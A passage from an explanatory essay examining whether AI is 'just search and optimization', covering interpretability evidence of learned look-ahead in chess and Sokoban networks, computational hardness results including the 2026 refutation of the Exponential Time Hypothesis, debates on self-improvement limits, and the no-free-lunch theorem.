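The trained network is also different from the procedure that produced it. After training, the weights are fixed, and running the network is a long series of multiplications and additions that does not involve computing a loss or following its slope. For one chess network, a single computer running the chess engine Stockfish would have needed about 24 years to label the training data, but the trained network estimates the value of a move in one pass. Facts about the training procedure, such as how long it takes or whether it finds the best possible weights, do not automatically apply to what the network can do.

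### Whether trained networks search internally

The network that Ruoss and colleagues trained plays chess without a search program. It estimates the chance of winning for each legal move, usually about thirty, and plays the move with the highest estimate. In blitz, or fast chess, against people on the website Lichess, it reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level. Against other programs it reached only 2299, while Stockfish with 1.5 seconds for each position reached 2940. Training had stored in the network's weights much of what Stockfish finds by searching, but far from all of it.

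Playing strength alone can't show how the network does this. It may have learned an enormous collection of rules of thumb, or something like look-ahead. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, examined the internal calculations of Leela's policy network. This network processes a position in a single pass through 15 layers and keeps a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares. They chose about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves and a weaker version does not. They counted each player's turn as one move, so the third move is the first player's second turn.

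In one experiment, Jenner and colleagues ran the network on a position and on a slightly altered copy, then replaced the numbers for one square in the first run with those from the second. Doing this to the square where the third move would land had an average effect equivalent to lowering the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, the most sensitive other square in each puzzle had an average effect equivalent to a drop from 50% to about 37%. They also found a component that carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. It has 4,096 connections between squares, and cutting one of them usually did more damage than cutting all the others. A simple classifier could identify the third move from the network's internal numbers 92% of the time, compared with 15% when it used numbers from a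 copy with random weights.

This is strong evidence of look-ahead, because the interventions changed the network's choice of move. But Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play in each position. They did not test whether the network compares several lines, which is closer to what people usually mean by search. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, examined positions with two promising lines and found that disturbing the squares that mattered for one line often made the network choose the other. A classifier could also extract some information about the seventh move from the network, though poorly. The amount of look-ahead varied greatly with the type of position.

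Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, divided the calculations of a newer Leela network into features, small units that each respond to something recognizable, such as the squares an enemy rook defends. The hundred features that mattered most for the network's first choice of move overlapped by an average of only 7% with the hundred that mattered most for its second. This fits the idea that the network evaluates candidate moves side by side, but it is weaker evidence than Cruz's, because the network calculates a move's score from its starting and ending squares, and different squares would tend to use different features anyway.

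In one of Lin and colleagues' examples, White can give checkmate in one move. The network gave that move a probability of 28.8%, but gave another move 35.8%. A conventional search program would not make this mistake, because it would try the checkmating move and find that it ends the game.

Sandmann and colleagues found thousands of similar cases by calculating which move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer. They call a puzzle "forgotten" when an intermediate layer has the right move but the final output does not. They repeated Jenner and colleagues' experiments on 8,648 of these puzzles and found that look-ahead was working as usual, but the last layers had shifted probability away from sacrifices and towards safer moves. When they adjusted the network's internal numbers to put less weight on the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles. Look-ahead is therefore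 only one influence on Leela's choice, and a learned preference for safer moves can override it.

Pattern recognition can also succeed where look-ahead struggles. In a chess fortress, the weaker side sets up a defence that the opponent can never break, so a program can look many moves ahead and still rate the opponent as ahead because of its extra pieces. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), by Daniel Monroe and the Leela team, gives an example in which their network correctly evaluates such a position as a draw and finds the only move that keeps the draw.

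The clearest case of learned search comes from the box-pushing game Sokoban, which is NP-hard in its general form, though the levels in this research were small. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) partly reverse-engineers a network that learned the game by reinforcement learning, with no planner built in. The network keeps grids of numbers that match the board. In one grid, for example, a high number means that a box on that square will go left. The network uses these grids to run what a programmer would call a two-way search with backtracking. It extends paths one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a path runs into an obstacle, a negative value travels back along it and erases the last few steps, which lets another path take over.

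Taufeeque and colleagues tested this account by erasing what the network had stored in these grids from one step to the next. The share of levels it solved fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they erased the contents of the other grids. They also made the connections that extend paths 1.4 times as strong, and the network then solved a 40-by-40 level, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards. The network learned to look ahead through gradient descent, a training method that does not look ahead itself.

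The evidence is thinner for language models. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) studied Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion weights. Some write "an" instead of "a" because they already represent a coming word such as "accountant". When completing rhyming couplets, the models often represented a rhyme in advance, but even the larger ones seldom planned far ahead.

Ma and Rui (*Where's the Plan?*, 2026) tested models from three families, with up to 70 billion weights. In the largest models, a classifier could predict the coming rhyme from the internal numbers at the end of the first line. But when Ma and Rui replaced those numbers with numbers from a couplet with a different rhyme, only Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme, in up to 63% of attempts. The other models kept relying on the rhyme word itself. A classifier can therefore find a plan that a model isn't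 using, so the interventions in the chess experiments are stronger evidence than the 92% accuracy.

### Selection and control

Systems that do optimize can do so in different ways. In *Selection vs Control*, Abram Demski, who works on AI alignment, distinguishes two of them. A selection process can try any candidate, see how good it is, and go back to try another, while a control process has to steer as it goes and can't undo what it has done. Demski gives examples instead of a formal definition, so some cases are borderline. A later essay, *Control vs Selection*, contrasts a heat-seeking missile, which keeps turning towards more heat, with an imaginary device that could teleport its user to any point and back until they found the target.

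Sampling five hundred answers and keeping one that passes a test is selection. An agent that sends an email or spends a laboratory's budget is doing control, because it gets only one attempt. Each training run follows a single path, but developers can save the weights, discard a bad run and start again, so training is mostly selection.

This matters for the second claim because results about computational hardness mostly concern the work needed to find a good candidate, which is a selection problem. An agent in the world also faces difficulties such as missing information and irreversible mistakes, which could make it fail even with unlimited computing power. It could also do its job well without solving any hard search problem.

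Demski also quotes a stricter definition, under which a system is an optimizer only if it internally searches for whatever scores best on an explicitly represented objective. A bottle cap doesn't qualify because it doesn't search for anything, even though its designers optimized it to keep water in the bottle. By this standard, only some neural networks are optimizers, although developers optimize all the networks they train. The Sokoban network comes fairly close, Leela's policy network is a mixed case, and a network that labels photographs is probably more like the bottle cap.

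### From "made by optimization" to "limited"

Some people who say AI is "just search and optimization" mean only that it contains no mysterious ingredient, which is true. Others infer that today's AI systems must be ordinary and limited because the methods that produced them are familiar and have known limits.

This does not follow, because a product can have properties that the process behind it lacks. For example, the Sokoban network can plan, although the gradient descent that trained it can't. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), the philosophers Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner describe a closely related error called the redescription fallacy, which is to conclude that a system can't have some ability merely because its workings also have a simpler description, such as arithmetic or next-word prediction. By the same reasoning, people couldn't think, since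 a brain is a collection of cells that exchange signals.

A critic who wants to repair the argument has to show that no system of this kind could have the ability in question. The most serious attempts use theorems about computational hardness and learning, and the word "just" adds nothing to those theorems.

Natural selection is the standard counterexample. Organisms vary, some leave more offspring than others, and their traits become more common. The process has no foresight, and someone who knew only these rules when the first cells appeared would have been unlikely to predict eyes, let alone animals that build telescopes. Natural selection also produced the human brain, and that origin is no reason to think the brain can't do physics.

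The comparison with evolution refutes the inference, but it gives no reason to expect gradient descent to achieve as much. Evolution had billions of years and a planet of organisms, each tested by a real environment, and most lineages still produced nothing like human intelligence. Developers also choose a fixed loss function, which evolution never had, and a poor choice can limit a system however long they train it.

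Neither "pattern recognizer" nor "general approximator of algorithms" describes large transformers very well. Ruoss and colleagues place their work in a growing literature that implies a "paradigm shift" from the first view to the second, but their own network is still well short of Stockfish. The puzzle solutions that Leela finds and then loses also show algorithm and habit competing inside one network.

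Often the label doesn't matter much. Narayanan's phrase "glorified hyperparameter search" may fairly describe how an AI would build its successor, but the effect on the world would still depend on how good the successor was.

### What knowing the mechanism predicts

A defender of the second claim can drop the general inference and still make a more useful point, that people who know how developers trained a system can often predict where it will fail. The chess network built by Ruoss and colleagues is a good example. When Stockfish finds a forced checkmate, it reports the number of moves instead of a score, so the researchers recorded every such position as a 100% chance of winning. A checkmate in three moves and a checkmate in five therefore counted as equally good in training. In actual games, the network sometimes switched between winning plans, risking a draw or even a loss in games it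 had won. This can be explained without looking inside the network. To address the problem, the researchers let Stockfish choose the move when the network's five best moves all scored above 99%.

Verifiers are an even better example. If nobody can check the answers, there is no way to choose among five hundred sampled attempts, and reinforcement learning has no reliable signal to train on. A slightly faulty verifier can be nearly as bad. Suppose it accepts every right answer and 1% of the wrong ones. If one attempt in a hundred is right, about half of the accepted answers are wrong. On a harder task, where one attempt in a thousand is right, about ten out of every eleven accepted answers are wrong. The need for a reliable verifier fits the record since 2024, in which AI has improved fastest on tasks that a computer can grade. It is also a good reason to doubt that success in mathematics will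 carry over unchanged to teaching or diplomacy.

But the mechanism does not predict every failure. Sandmann and colleagues checked whether Leela's training objective caused the forgotten puzzles. Since the policy learns to match the results of tree search, they ran the same kind of search on those puzzles. On average, it spent 93.1% of its visits on the correct move, so the objective would have rewarded the right answer. More likely, caution suited to ordinary games carried over to rare positions where it was a mistake. Minimizing the loss does not determine how a network behaves in positions unlike those it trained on, so even someone who knew the objective and the training method exactly would have had to examine the network layer by layer to discover this.

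## Computational hardness: what it rules out and what it does not

Computational complexity theory provides the strongest support for the claim that AI faces known limits, because its results apply to any program. But most of these results concern the worst case and very large inputs, and some of the best known are conjectures, one of which was disproved in October 2026.

### P, NP and the worst case

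Suppose one method takes n³ steps on an input of size n, another takes 2^n, and a third is in between. The table shows how long each would take on a computer that does a billion steps a second.

| Input size | n³ steps | 1.618^n steps | 2^n steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 microseconds | 15 microseconds | 1 millisecond |
| 50 | 0.1 milliseconds | 28 seconds | 13 days |
| 100 | 1 millisecond | 25,000 years | 40 trillion years |

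The class P contains the problems that some program can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps stays below a fixed power of the input size n, such as n³. The class NP contains the problems whose solutions a program can check that quickly. In *Fifty Years of P vs. NP and the Possibility of the Impossible* (2022), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A program can check a proposed group by looking up 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a method for finding such a group that is much faster than trying every set of 300 people.

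The standard NP problem is satisfiability, or SAT. The input is a list of conditions on variables that can each be true or false, and the task is to decide whether some assignment meets all the conditions at once. In 3-SAT, each condition, or clause, joins three variables with "or", and any of them can have a "not" in front. For example:

(A or B or not C) and (not A or C or D) and (not B or not C or not D).

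Making A and C true and B false satisfies all three clauses, whatever D is. Four variables allow only 16 assignments, but 100 variables allow 2^100. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (John D. Cook, 2026) describes a method from 1985 that solves 3-SAT in about 1.618^n steps, shown in the middle column of the table. That is far fewer steps than trying every assignment, but the number still grows exponentially.

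In 1971 Stephen Cook proved that a program can quickly translate any problem in NP into a SAT formula that has a solution exactly when the original problem does. A fast method for SAT would therefore give a fast method for every problem in NP, and P would equal NP. A problem is NP-hard if every NP problem translates into it in this way, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Tens of thousands of problems are NP-complete, including the search for 300 mutual friends. Each translates quickly into all the others, so either all of them have fast methods or none does.

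Most theorists believe that P does not equal NP, but a proof would only concern the worst case. It would show that every program is slow on some inputs as inputs grow without limit, not how hard any particular input is. For example, a formula with a million clauses is trivial if the variable A appears without a "not" in every clause, because making A true satisfies them all.

In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, Fortnow points out that whether P equals NP might not determine which problems we can solve in practice. P might equal NP because of an algorithm too slow to use, or P might differ from NP while existing solvers and neural networks work well on the problems people care about.

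### Faster hardware and exponential search

Robert Marks argues in Mind Matters' *Moore or Less* that exponential growth in computer speed does little for search, because the number of possibilities also grows exponentially with the size of the problem. If a computer can try every setting of 100,000 bits in a year, a computer twice as fast can handle only 100,001 bits in that time, because each extra bit doubles the number of settings. After forty doublings, the computer is over a trillion times as fast but can handle only 100,040 bits. Using a trillion computers in parallel gives the same result. Marks concludes that faster machines help AI only marginally wherever it relies on search, which he says includes training neural networks.

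The arithmetic is right, but the choice of 100,000 bits makes the gain look smaller than it would be. No computer could try 2^100,000 settings. A machine that tried a billion billion settings a second could try every setting of about 85 bits in a year, and forty doublings would raise that to 125 bits, nearly 50% more.

The same reasoning applies to games. If every position allows b moves, looking d turns ahead means examining b^d positions. A machine that is s times as fast can therefore look

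log s / log b

turns further ahead. Chess positions usually allow about thirty moves, so a machine 1,000 times as fast gains only about two turns, one for each player. Real chess programs do better by pruning. Once a program has found one reply that refutes a move, it can ignore the other replies to that move. If it always examined the best move first, it would have to look at only about the square root of the number of positions, and the faster machine would gain about four turns.

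Marks's argument is sound for an unguided search, but it holds b fixed, and heuristics and learning can change b. Suppose a learned policy narrows thirty legal moves to three worth examining. A program that can examine a billion positions can then look about nineteen turns ahead, compared with six without the policy. Looking that far by brute force would require a machine about seven billion billion times as fast. The policy also makes faster hardware more useful, since a thousandfold speed-up adds six turns instead of two. However, the program may discard the right move, as Leela's policy network does with some sacrifices.

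A learned evaluation reduces the search in another way, by letting a program stop early and estimate who is winning. The chess network that Ruoss and colleagues trained chooses moves without building a tree of future positions.

Training fits the argument even less well. That network has 270 million weights, and if each could take only two values, trying every combination would require 2^270,000,000 attempts. Gradient descent took only ten million steps, because the slope of the loss shows which way to move every weight at once. It is not guaranteed to find the best weights, which can be NP-hard, but the network plays well without them.

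### Hard problems that computers solve

In 2016 the mathematician Bill Cook and his colleagues looked for the shortest walk that visits Britain's pubs and returns to its starting point, an instance of the travelling salesman problem. Fortnow recounts that people complained about missing pubs, so the team doubled its list to 49,687. The number of possible routes has more than 211,000 digits. The team found a route of about 64,000 kilometres and proved that no other is shorter. It also found a tour of more than two million stars that is at most 0.0024% longer than the shortest possible.

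SAT solvers have made similar progress. Gwern quotes results from 2012 in which a planning program found a solution to a formula with nearly 20 million variables and 70 million clauses. This took 14.5 seconds, not counting the time needed to write the formula, and the program never had to undo a choice.

The leading method is conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL). The solver guesses a value for one variable, works out which other values must follow, and then guesses again. When it reaches a contradiction, it identifies the guesses responsible and adds a new clause that forbids that combination. For example, if a formula contains the clauses (not A or B) and (not A or not B), making A true forces B to be both true and false, so the solver adds the clause (not A). In a formula with 100 variables, that clause rules out 2^99 assignments, half of the total.

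Nobody fully understands why this works so well on formulas from industry, and published results probably make it look more reliable than it is. Commenters on a 2024 post at the blog Computational Complexity noted that solvers often fail in practice, that researchers seldom publish the failures, and that it is easy to write small formulas that defeat them. A well-known example encodes the false statement that 21 pigeons can fit into 20 holes with one pigeon in each. A child can see the contradiction, but theorists have proved that the work for a solver that relies on clause learning alone grows exponentially with the number of pigeons.

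"Optiland" is Fortnow's name for a world that has most of the benefits of P = NP and still has secure cryptography. In theory, those benefits and secure cryptography seem to conflict. In 1995 the complexity theorist Russell Impagliazzo described five worlds that might be ours. In Heuristica, NP problems are hard in the worst case but easy on average. In Cryptomania, people can exchange secret messages over open channels. No world can be both, because a code is secure only if the problem behind it is hard on average.

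In a 2024 post, Fortnow resolves the conflict by distinguishing average problems from those people meet in practice. Cryptographers choose problems because they are hard and test them for years. Problems from nature or business were not chosen that way, and they tend to be easier than the worst cases. Fortnow admits that he has no mathematical account of what makes them easier, so nobody can say in advance which practical problems will be tractable.

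Fortnow has grown more confident in Optiland. In Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), he wrote that students once learned to give up when a problem turned out to be NP-complete, but that NP-completeness is now "a starting point to try other approaches". In 2022 he had thought AI was a long way from filling in the details of the informal proofs in his papers. By *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), on the same blog, AI was finding the proofs itself. Theorists had expected this to be one of the main results of P = NP, since a fast method for NP problems would find a proof of any theorem whose formal proof is not too long. Fortnow now asks what anyone could do with P = NP, apart from breaking codes, that they can't already do by other means.

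If P = NP and the algorithm were fast enough, it would be guaranteed to work on every case. Solvers and neural networks fail on some cases, and engineers often can't tell beforehand which ones. Cryptography isn't guaranteed to be secure either. It depends on the difficulty of particular problems, such as factoring large numbers, that nobody has shown to be NP-complete, so a new method could break a widely used code without settling P versus NP.

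### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

If P does not equal NP, SAT has no polynomial-time method, but it could still have one that takes far fewer than 2^n steps on formulas with n variables. In 1999 Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi conjectured a limit on how fast such a method could be. Under their Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), there is some constant c above zero for which every method takes at least 2^(cn) steps on the hardest 3-SAT formulas. A stronger version, SETH, concerns k-SAT, in which clauses can have up to k variables. Under SETH, for any ε above zero, there is some k for which no method can solve k-SAT in 2^((1 − ε)n) steps. This means that the most a method could reduce the exponent, compared with exhaustive search, shrinks toward zero as clauses get longer.

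Both conjectures are false. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes the algorithm that OpenAI announced in October, which decides k-SAT for every fixed k and even counts the solutions. Apart from a factor that grows only polynomially, it takes at most

2^(C × n × log log n / √(log n))

steps, where C is a constant. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted ETH independently.

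The exponent in exhaustive search is n. In the new algorithm, it is n multiplied by a fraction that shrinks towards zero, so for any c above zero the exponent eventually falls below cn, which is enough to refute ETH. But the fraction shrinks very slowly, as the formula shows if C is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2.

| Number of variables | Exponent as a share of n |
|---|---|
| 2^16 (65,536) | 1 |
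| 2^64 | 0.75 |
| 2^256 | 0.5 |
| 2^1,024 | 0.31 |
| 2^65,536 | 0.06 |

For the exponent to be half that of exhaustive search, a formula would need nearly a thousandth as many variables as there are atoms in the observable universe, which has roughly 2^266. The actual algorithm is much worse. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Stefan Szeider used the settings in OpenAI's paper to calculate when the algorithm stops being an exhaustive search. Even the version with the best bound tries every assignment on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with 39,457 digits. For the version in the main text, the threshold is 2^(10^10) variables. The record-breaking algorithm is therefore an exhaustive search on every formula that fits into any computer. Fortnow expects that no version of it will ever beat CDCL.

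Simpler proofs appeared within days, but they don't guarantee a practical method either. For every ε above zero, Shiva Kintali's version, which Cook quotes, solves 3-SAT in 2^(εn) steps times a constant times a power of the formula's length. Both the constant and the power depend on ε, and the stated result doesn't limit how quickly they grow as ε shrinks.

The refutation matters more to the theory of other problems. Researchers had used ETH and SETH to prove many conditional limits of the form "if ETH is true, no method for this problem is faster than that". For example, ETH implied that trying every group of k people, which takes about n^k steps, was essentially the best way to find k mutual friends among n people. SETH implied that finding two perpendicular vectors in a list of n takes close to n² steps. The proofs are still valid, but they no longer support their conclusions because they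 start from a false assumption. Computational Complexity stresses that the conclusions might still be true.

One group of these results concerned attention, the central calculation in today's language models. A transformer's attention mechanism compares every token with every other, so a text of n tokens needs about n² comparisons, and a text ten times as long needs a hundred times as many. Theorists had proved that, if SETH is true, no method can avoid this quadratic growth in general and still give accurate results. That limit is no longer supported, but transformers are no faster. The proofs worked by translating SAT into problems about attention, which shows that a fast method for attention would give a fast method for SAT, but not the reverse. Engineers had already been avoiding the quadratic growth for years by skipping most comparisons and accepting approximate results.

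The new algorithm doesn't speed up the travelling salesman problem either, even though that problem and SAT are both NP-complete. A simple translation into SAT uses one variable for each combination of a city and a place in the route, so 100 cities become 10,000 variables. Even if solving SAT with n variables took only 2^(n/100) steps, the search would take 2^100 steps, about as many as the best direct method. The same difficulty affects Subset Sum, the problem of choosing numbers from a list so that they add up to a target. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue that Fortnow had Claude compile, lists a separate improvement for Subset Sum, from roughly 2^(0.5n) steps to 2^(0.49n) for n numbers. With 100 numbers, that halves the work.

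ETH's failure also shows how weak the evidence for a hardness conjecture can be. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) contains a draft that Gasarch wrote about two years earlier on why theorists believe such conjectures. For two well-known conjectures, which concern problems with known n² and n³ methods, his main reason was that many people had tried to find something faster and failed. The case for P ≠ NP is stronger, because a fast method for any one NP-complete problem would solve all the others too. Gasarch published the draft, remarking that it was dated, "but that's the point". Years of failed attempts are good evidence that a faster method is hard for people to find, but weaker evidence that none exists.

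Anyone who cited ETH as a limit on AI was therefore wrong about the mathematics, but their practical predictions are no worse than before. The theoretical worst case of 3-SAT changed drastically without affecting any formula that anyone will ever solve, so ETH can't have been what limits real solvers.

### Limits that AI proved

AI systems also proved new limits in the same months. OpenAI's October collection includes a proof of the unique games conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. According to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026), the conjecture is roughly that satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard, even if a poor approximation is enough.

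In a unique game, each variable takes one of a fixed set of values, and each constraint links two variables so that the value of either determines the value of the other. If some assignment meets every constraint, a program can easily find one by trying each value for one variable and following the consequences. The problem becomes hard when a few constraints have to fail. With enough possible values, it is NP-hard to distinguish games in which some assignment meets at least 99% of the constraints from games in which none meets more than 1%. The theorem also covers percentages closer to 100 and 0.

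The theorem also limits how closely solutions to many other problems can be approximated. Suppose a city wants cameras at as few junctions as possible, with a camera at one or both ends of every street. A planner can pick any street that has no camera yet, put cameras at both of its ends, and repeat until every street has one. The streets the planner picks share no junctions, so even the best plan needs a separate camera for each of them. This method therefore never uses more than twice the minimum. *OpenAI Math Collection* lists a proof that it is NP-hard to guarantee any fixed ratio below two, such as 1.99.

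Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that, for many optimization problems, the theorem implies that it is NP-hard to do even slightly better than semidefinite programming, a standard technique. One example is Max-Cut, the problem of dividing a network into two parts so that as many links as possible run between them. A method from the 1990s guarantees about 87.8% of the maximum number of links, and guaranteeing any more is NP-hard.

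This weakens the reply to hardness arguments that a nearly perfect solution is good enough, because a nearly perfect solution is sometimes as hard to guarantee as a perfect one. But the limit applies only to worst-case guarantees, and only if P ≠ NP. A planner with a real street map and a good solver would usually do far better than twice the minimum.

In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) calls it the most important complexity result of the year so far. The proof concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square grid. For a grid with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. With n rows, each combines n! products, which is more than two billion billion for n = 20. The determinant's minus signs allow a shortcut, so a computer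 can find it in about n³ steps, but nobody knows a fast method for the permanent. Such a method would be useful because the permanent counts things like the ways to assign n workers to n jobs when each worker can do only some of them.

In the 1970s Leslie Valiant suggested that it might be easier to prove the two different if programs could use only addition and multiplication. VP is roughly the class of expressions that such programs can calculate in polynomially many operations. VNP is a larger class, and the permanent is one of its hardest members. Anthropic proved that the permanent needs at least

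2^(c × (log n)^(4/3))

operations, where c is a constant. If c is 1, this equals n raised to the power (log n)^(1/3). The power rises without limit, so no polynomial is ever enough. But it is only 2 when n is 256, and 3 when n is 134 million. A grid with 256 rows has 256² entries, so at that size the bound amounts to one operation for each entry. The best known methods for the permanent take about 2^n. The theorem is as far from practical sizes as the ETH algorithm is.

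Unlike the limits on approximation, this limit holds whether or not P equals NP. It doesn't settle whether P equals NP, because ordinary programs can do more than add and multiply. For example, they can use a number's digits to determine their next step. According to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), nothing in the October collection brought an answer closer either.

Fortnow doubts that people or machines will prove P ≠ NP soon. A proof would have to show that no efficient program, including a neural network with any possible weights, can solve a problem like finding 300 mutual friends. A reader of Computational Complexity replied that AI might soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematical research in months. The reader cited the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres, which mathematicians eventually proved even though it also concerned every possible arrangement.

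### Naam's argument and Gwern's replies

Naam argued against rapid self-improvement using a model, inspired by chemistry, in which the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. He noted that a dollar buys trillions of times more computing than it did when computational chemistry began in the 1950s, yet simulating molecules is still hard. Even the fastest and least accurate methods take time that grows with the square of the system's size. In a follow-up that Gwern quotes, Naam reported a reader's spreadsheet in which the gains converged on a ceiling for almost any difficulty that rose faster than intelligence.

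The convergence assumes that each generation gets no more computing power than the last, which Gwern rejects. Under Naam's square rule, doubling intelligence takes four times as much computing power. If computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, close to the recent growth in sales of AI chips, intelligence would double every eighteen months for as long as that growth lasted. If difficulty instead grew exponentially, so that each extra unit of intelligence doubled the computing power required, the same growth would add about 1.3 units a year, which is steady progress rather than an explosion. Neither calculation is a forecast, because nobody has a unit of intelligence or a measured difficulty curve, but they show that Naam's ceiling comes from fixed resources at least as much as from complexity.

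Gwern also denies that most useful tasks are hard in the sense complexity theorists use. Naam cited protein folding as exponentially difficult in some important cases. Fortnow reports that AlphaFold, which DeepMind announced in 2020, predicted protein shapes almost as accurately as experiments do. AlphaFold did not solve the worst case. But biologists are mostly interested in proteins from living things, which have to fold reliably to work, and DeepMind could train the system on known examples of them.

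Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, made a similar argument about mathematics. He wrote that because some mathematical problems will always be too hard for computers, people who can work on them "need never fear for lack of work". He gave chess and Go as examples of what machines had already mastered. Gwern points out that these games, on boards of unlimited size, belong to the same kind of difficult class. Machines beat human players anyway, and after 2026 computational hardness looks unlikely to do much to protect mathematicians' work.

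People and machines also avoid hardness by changing the task. A robot that sees badly can work in a warehouse if the owner paints lines on the floor. A program can use randomness and accept a tiny chance of error, specialize in the inputs it is likely to receive, or settle for an approximation. The unique games theorem limits only approximation, and only in the worst case.

Gwern also replies that complexity classes deliberately ignore speed. Two agents can face the same limit while one is a million times faster. How much this matters depends on how the work grows with the input size n. The faster agent can handle inputs 1,000 times as large if the work grows like n², and 100 times as large if it grows like n³. If the work grows like 2^n, the faster agent can handle only about twenty more variables. The reply is therefore strong for the first two kinds of problem, but for truly exponential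 ones the original argument holds, and the best agent solves only slightly larger problems than its rivals.

Even so, a slight advantage can have large consequences. Gwern compares the chess program Komodo, rated 3358 in 2016, with Magnus Carlsen, whose peak rating is 2882. The difference implies that Komodo would win about 94% of games against Carlsen and, because small advantages accumulate, about 99.8% of five-game matches. An investor who beats the market by one percentage point a year can also make a fortune. These examples are all contests, where a small lead can decide who wins. In medicine, a treatment plan that is 1% closer to the best possible may help patients only about 1% more, so this reply works better for business and war than for science.

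Gwern's comparison with animals is more general. A house mouse has 71 million neurons, a cat 760 million and a person 86 billion. Returns seem to diminish, since a cat has eleven times as many neurons as a mouse and still has trouble catching one. But the hundredfold increase from cats to people produced a species that went to the moon. Diminishing returns and enormous consequences can therefore occur together. Gwern illustrates this with an imaginary roundworm that has 302 neurons and uses complexity theory to prove that a larger brain could never be worth the food. Brains differ in more than size, so the comparison doesn't measure how much extra computing would help.

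Most of the hardness results apply to people too. Aaronson, whom Gwern quotes, writes that P ≠ NP would plausibly limit human brains as much as electronic computers. To surpass people, machines would need only "imperfect heuristics better than the imperfect heuristics" that evolution gave us, not a fast way to solve NP problems. The argument about faster hardware also applies to people, because doubling the number of mathematicians who check cases by hand adds just one bit to the search. Human scientists made their discoveries despite these limits, so the limits alone don't rule out similar discoveries by machines.

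Some of Gwern's other points favour only machines. Companies can run many copies of a trained model, the advantage behind Besiroglu's case for explosive growth, and engineers can give a program more memory or a faster processor, which they can't do for a brain. Pebblebed's essay against superintelligence is right that a much cleverer machine would face the same hard problems as people. But that implies the machine would gain little only if people are already close to the best that any physical system can do on those problems. No theorem in complexity theory shows that they are, and in chess they clearly weren't.

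## Theoretical limits on learning

Complexity theory measures the work needed to solve a fully stated problem. A learner may also have too few examples to determine the answer, however much computing power it has. Critics of machine learning cite theorems about this, along with proofs that training is hard, that transformers cannot compute certain things and that no model can avoid every mistake. Most of these theorems are sound, but they usually cover all possible problems, while an AI system only has to handle the ones it encounters.

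### No free lunch

In 1996 David Wolpert proved that, averaged over all possible problems, every learner does equally well on cases it has not seen. A small example shows why. Three objects, A, B and C, each have a label of 0 or 1, so there are eight possible labellings. A learner sees the labels of A and B and must predict the label of C. The table compares a learner that repeats B's label with one that predicts the opposite.

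| A | B | C | Repeats B's label | Predicts the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | right | wrong |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | wrong | right |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | wrong | right |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | right | wrong |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | right | wrong |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | wrong | right |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | wrong | right |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | right | wrong |

Each learner is right for four of the eight possible labellings, and no other learner can do better. Whatever the labels of A and B, exactly two labellings still fit, and they disagree about C, so any prediction for C is right for only one of them.

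In 1997 Wolpert and William Macready proved a similar theorem for optimization. Averaged over all functions, every method that never tries the same point twice does equally well, so a method that always moves uphill finds low points as fast as one that moves downhill.

These averages treat every labelling or function as equally likely. For the three objects, that is the same as deciding each label by a separate fair coin toss, so the labels already seen don't help predict the next one. Under a different assumption, one learner can do better than another. Suppose the two labellings in which all three objects agree have a probability of 1/4 each, and the other six have 1/12 each. The learner that repeats B's label is then right two thirds of the time, and the learner that predicts the opposite label is right one third of the time.

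Whether the theorem matters in practice therefore depends on how much real problems resemble coin tosses. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given piece of data. A very short program can output a million zeros, but most strings have no program much shorter than the string itself. At most one string in 500,000 can be shortened by 20 bits. Coin-toss labels can almost never be compressed much, but Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of many real datasets substantially.

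They also found that neural networks favour simple patterns. They turned tables of data on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays into images, gave them to networks designed for photographs, and could still prove that the networks would generalize. OpenAI's GPT-3 gave much higher probabilities to number sequences that follow simple rules, and so did untrained language models with random weights.

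This evidence probably overstates how simple the world is, because researchers collect datasets in which they expect to find a pattern. It still shows that the theorem's average is a poor guide to the problems people give to machines. The theorem does establish that no learner is best at everything and that learning always relies on some assumption about the world, but these limits apply to people as well as machines.

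### How many examples a learner needs

Classical learning theory offers guarantees when the learner chooses from a limited set of models. It measures the set's flexibility by its Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of points that the models can label in every possible way. Straight lines that divide a plane have a VC dimension of 3. They can label the three corners of a triangle in all eight ways, but they cannot label any four points in every possible way. For example, no line separates one diagonal pair of a square's corners from the other pair.

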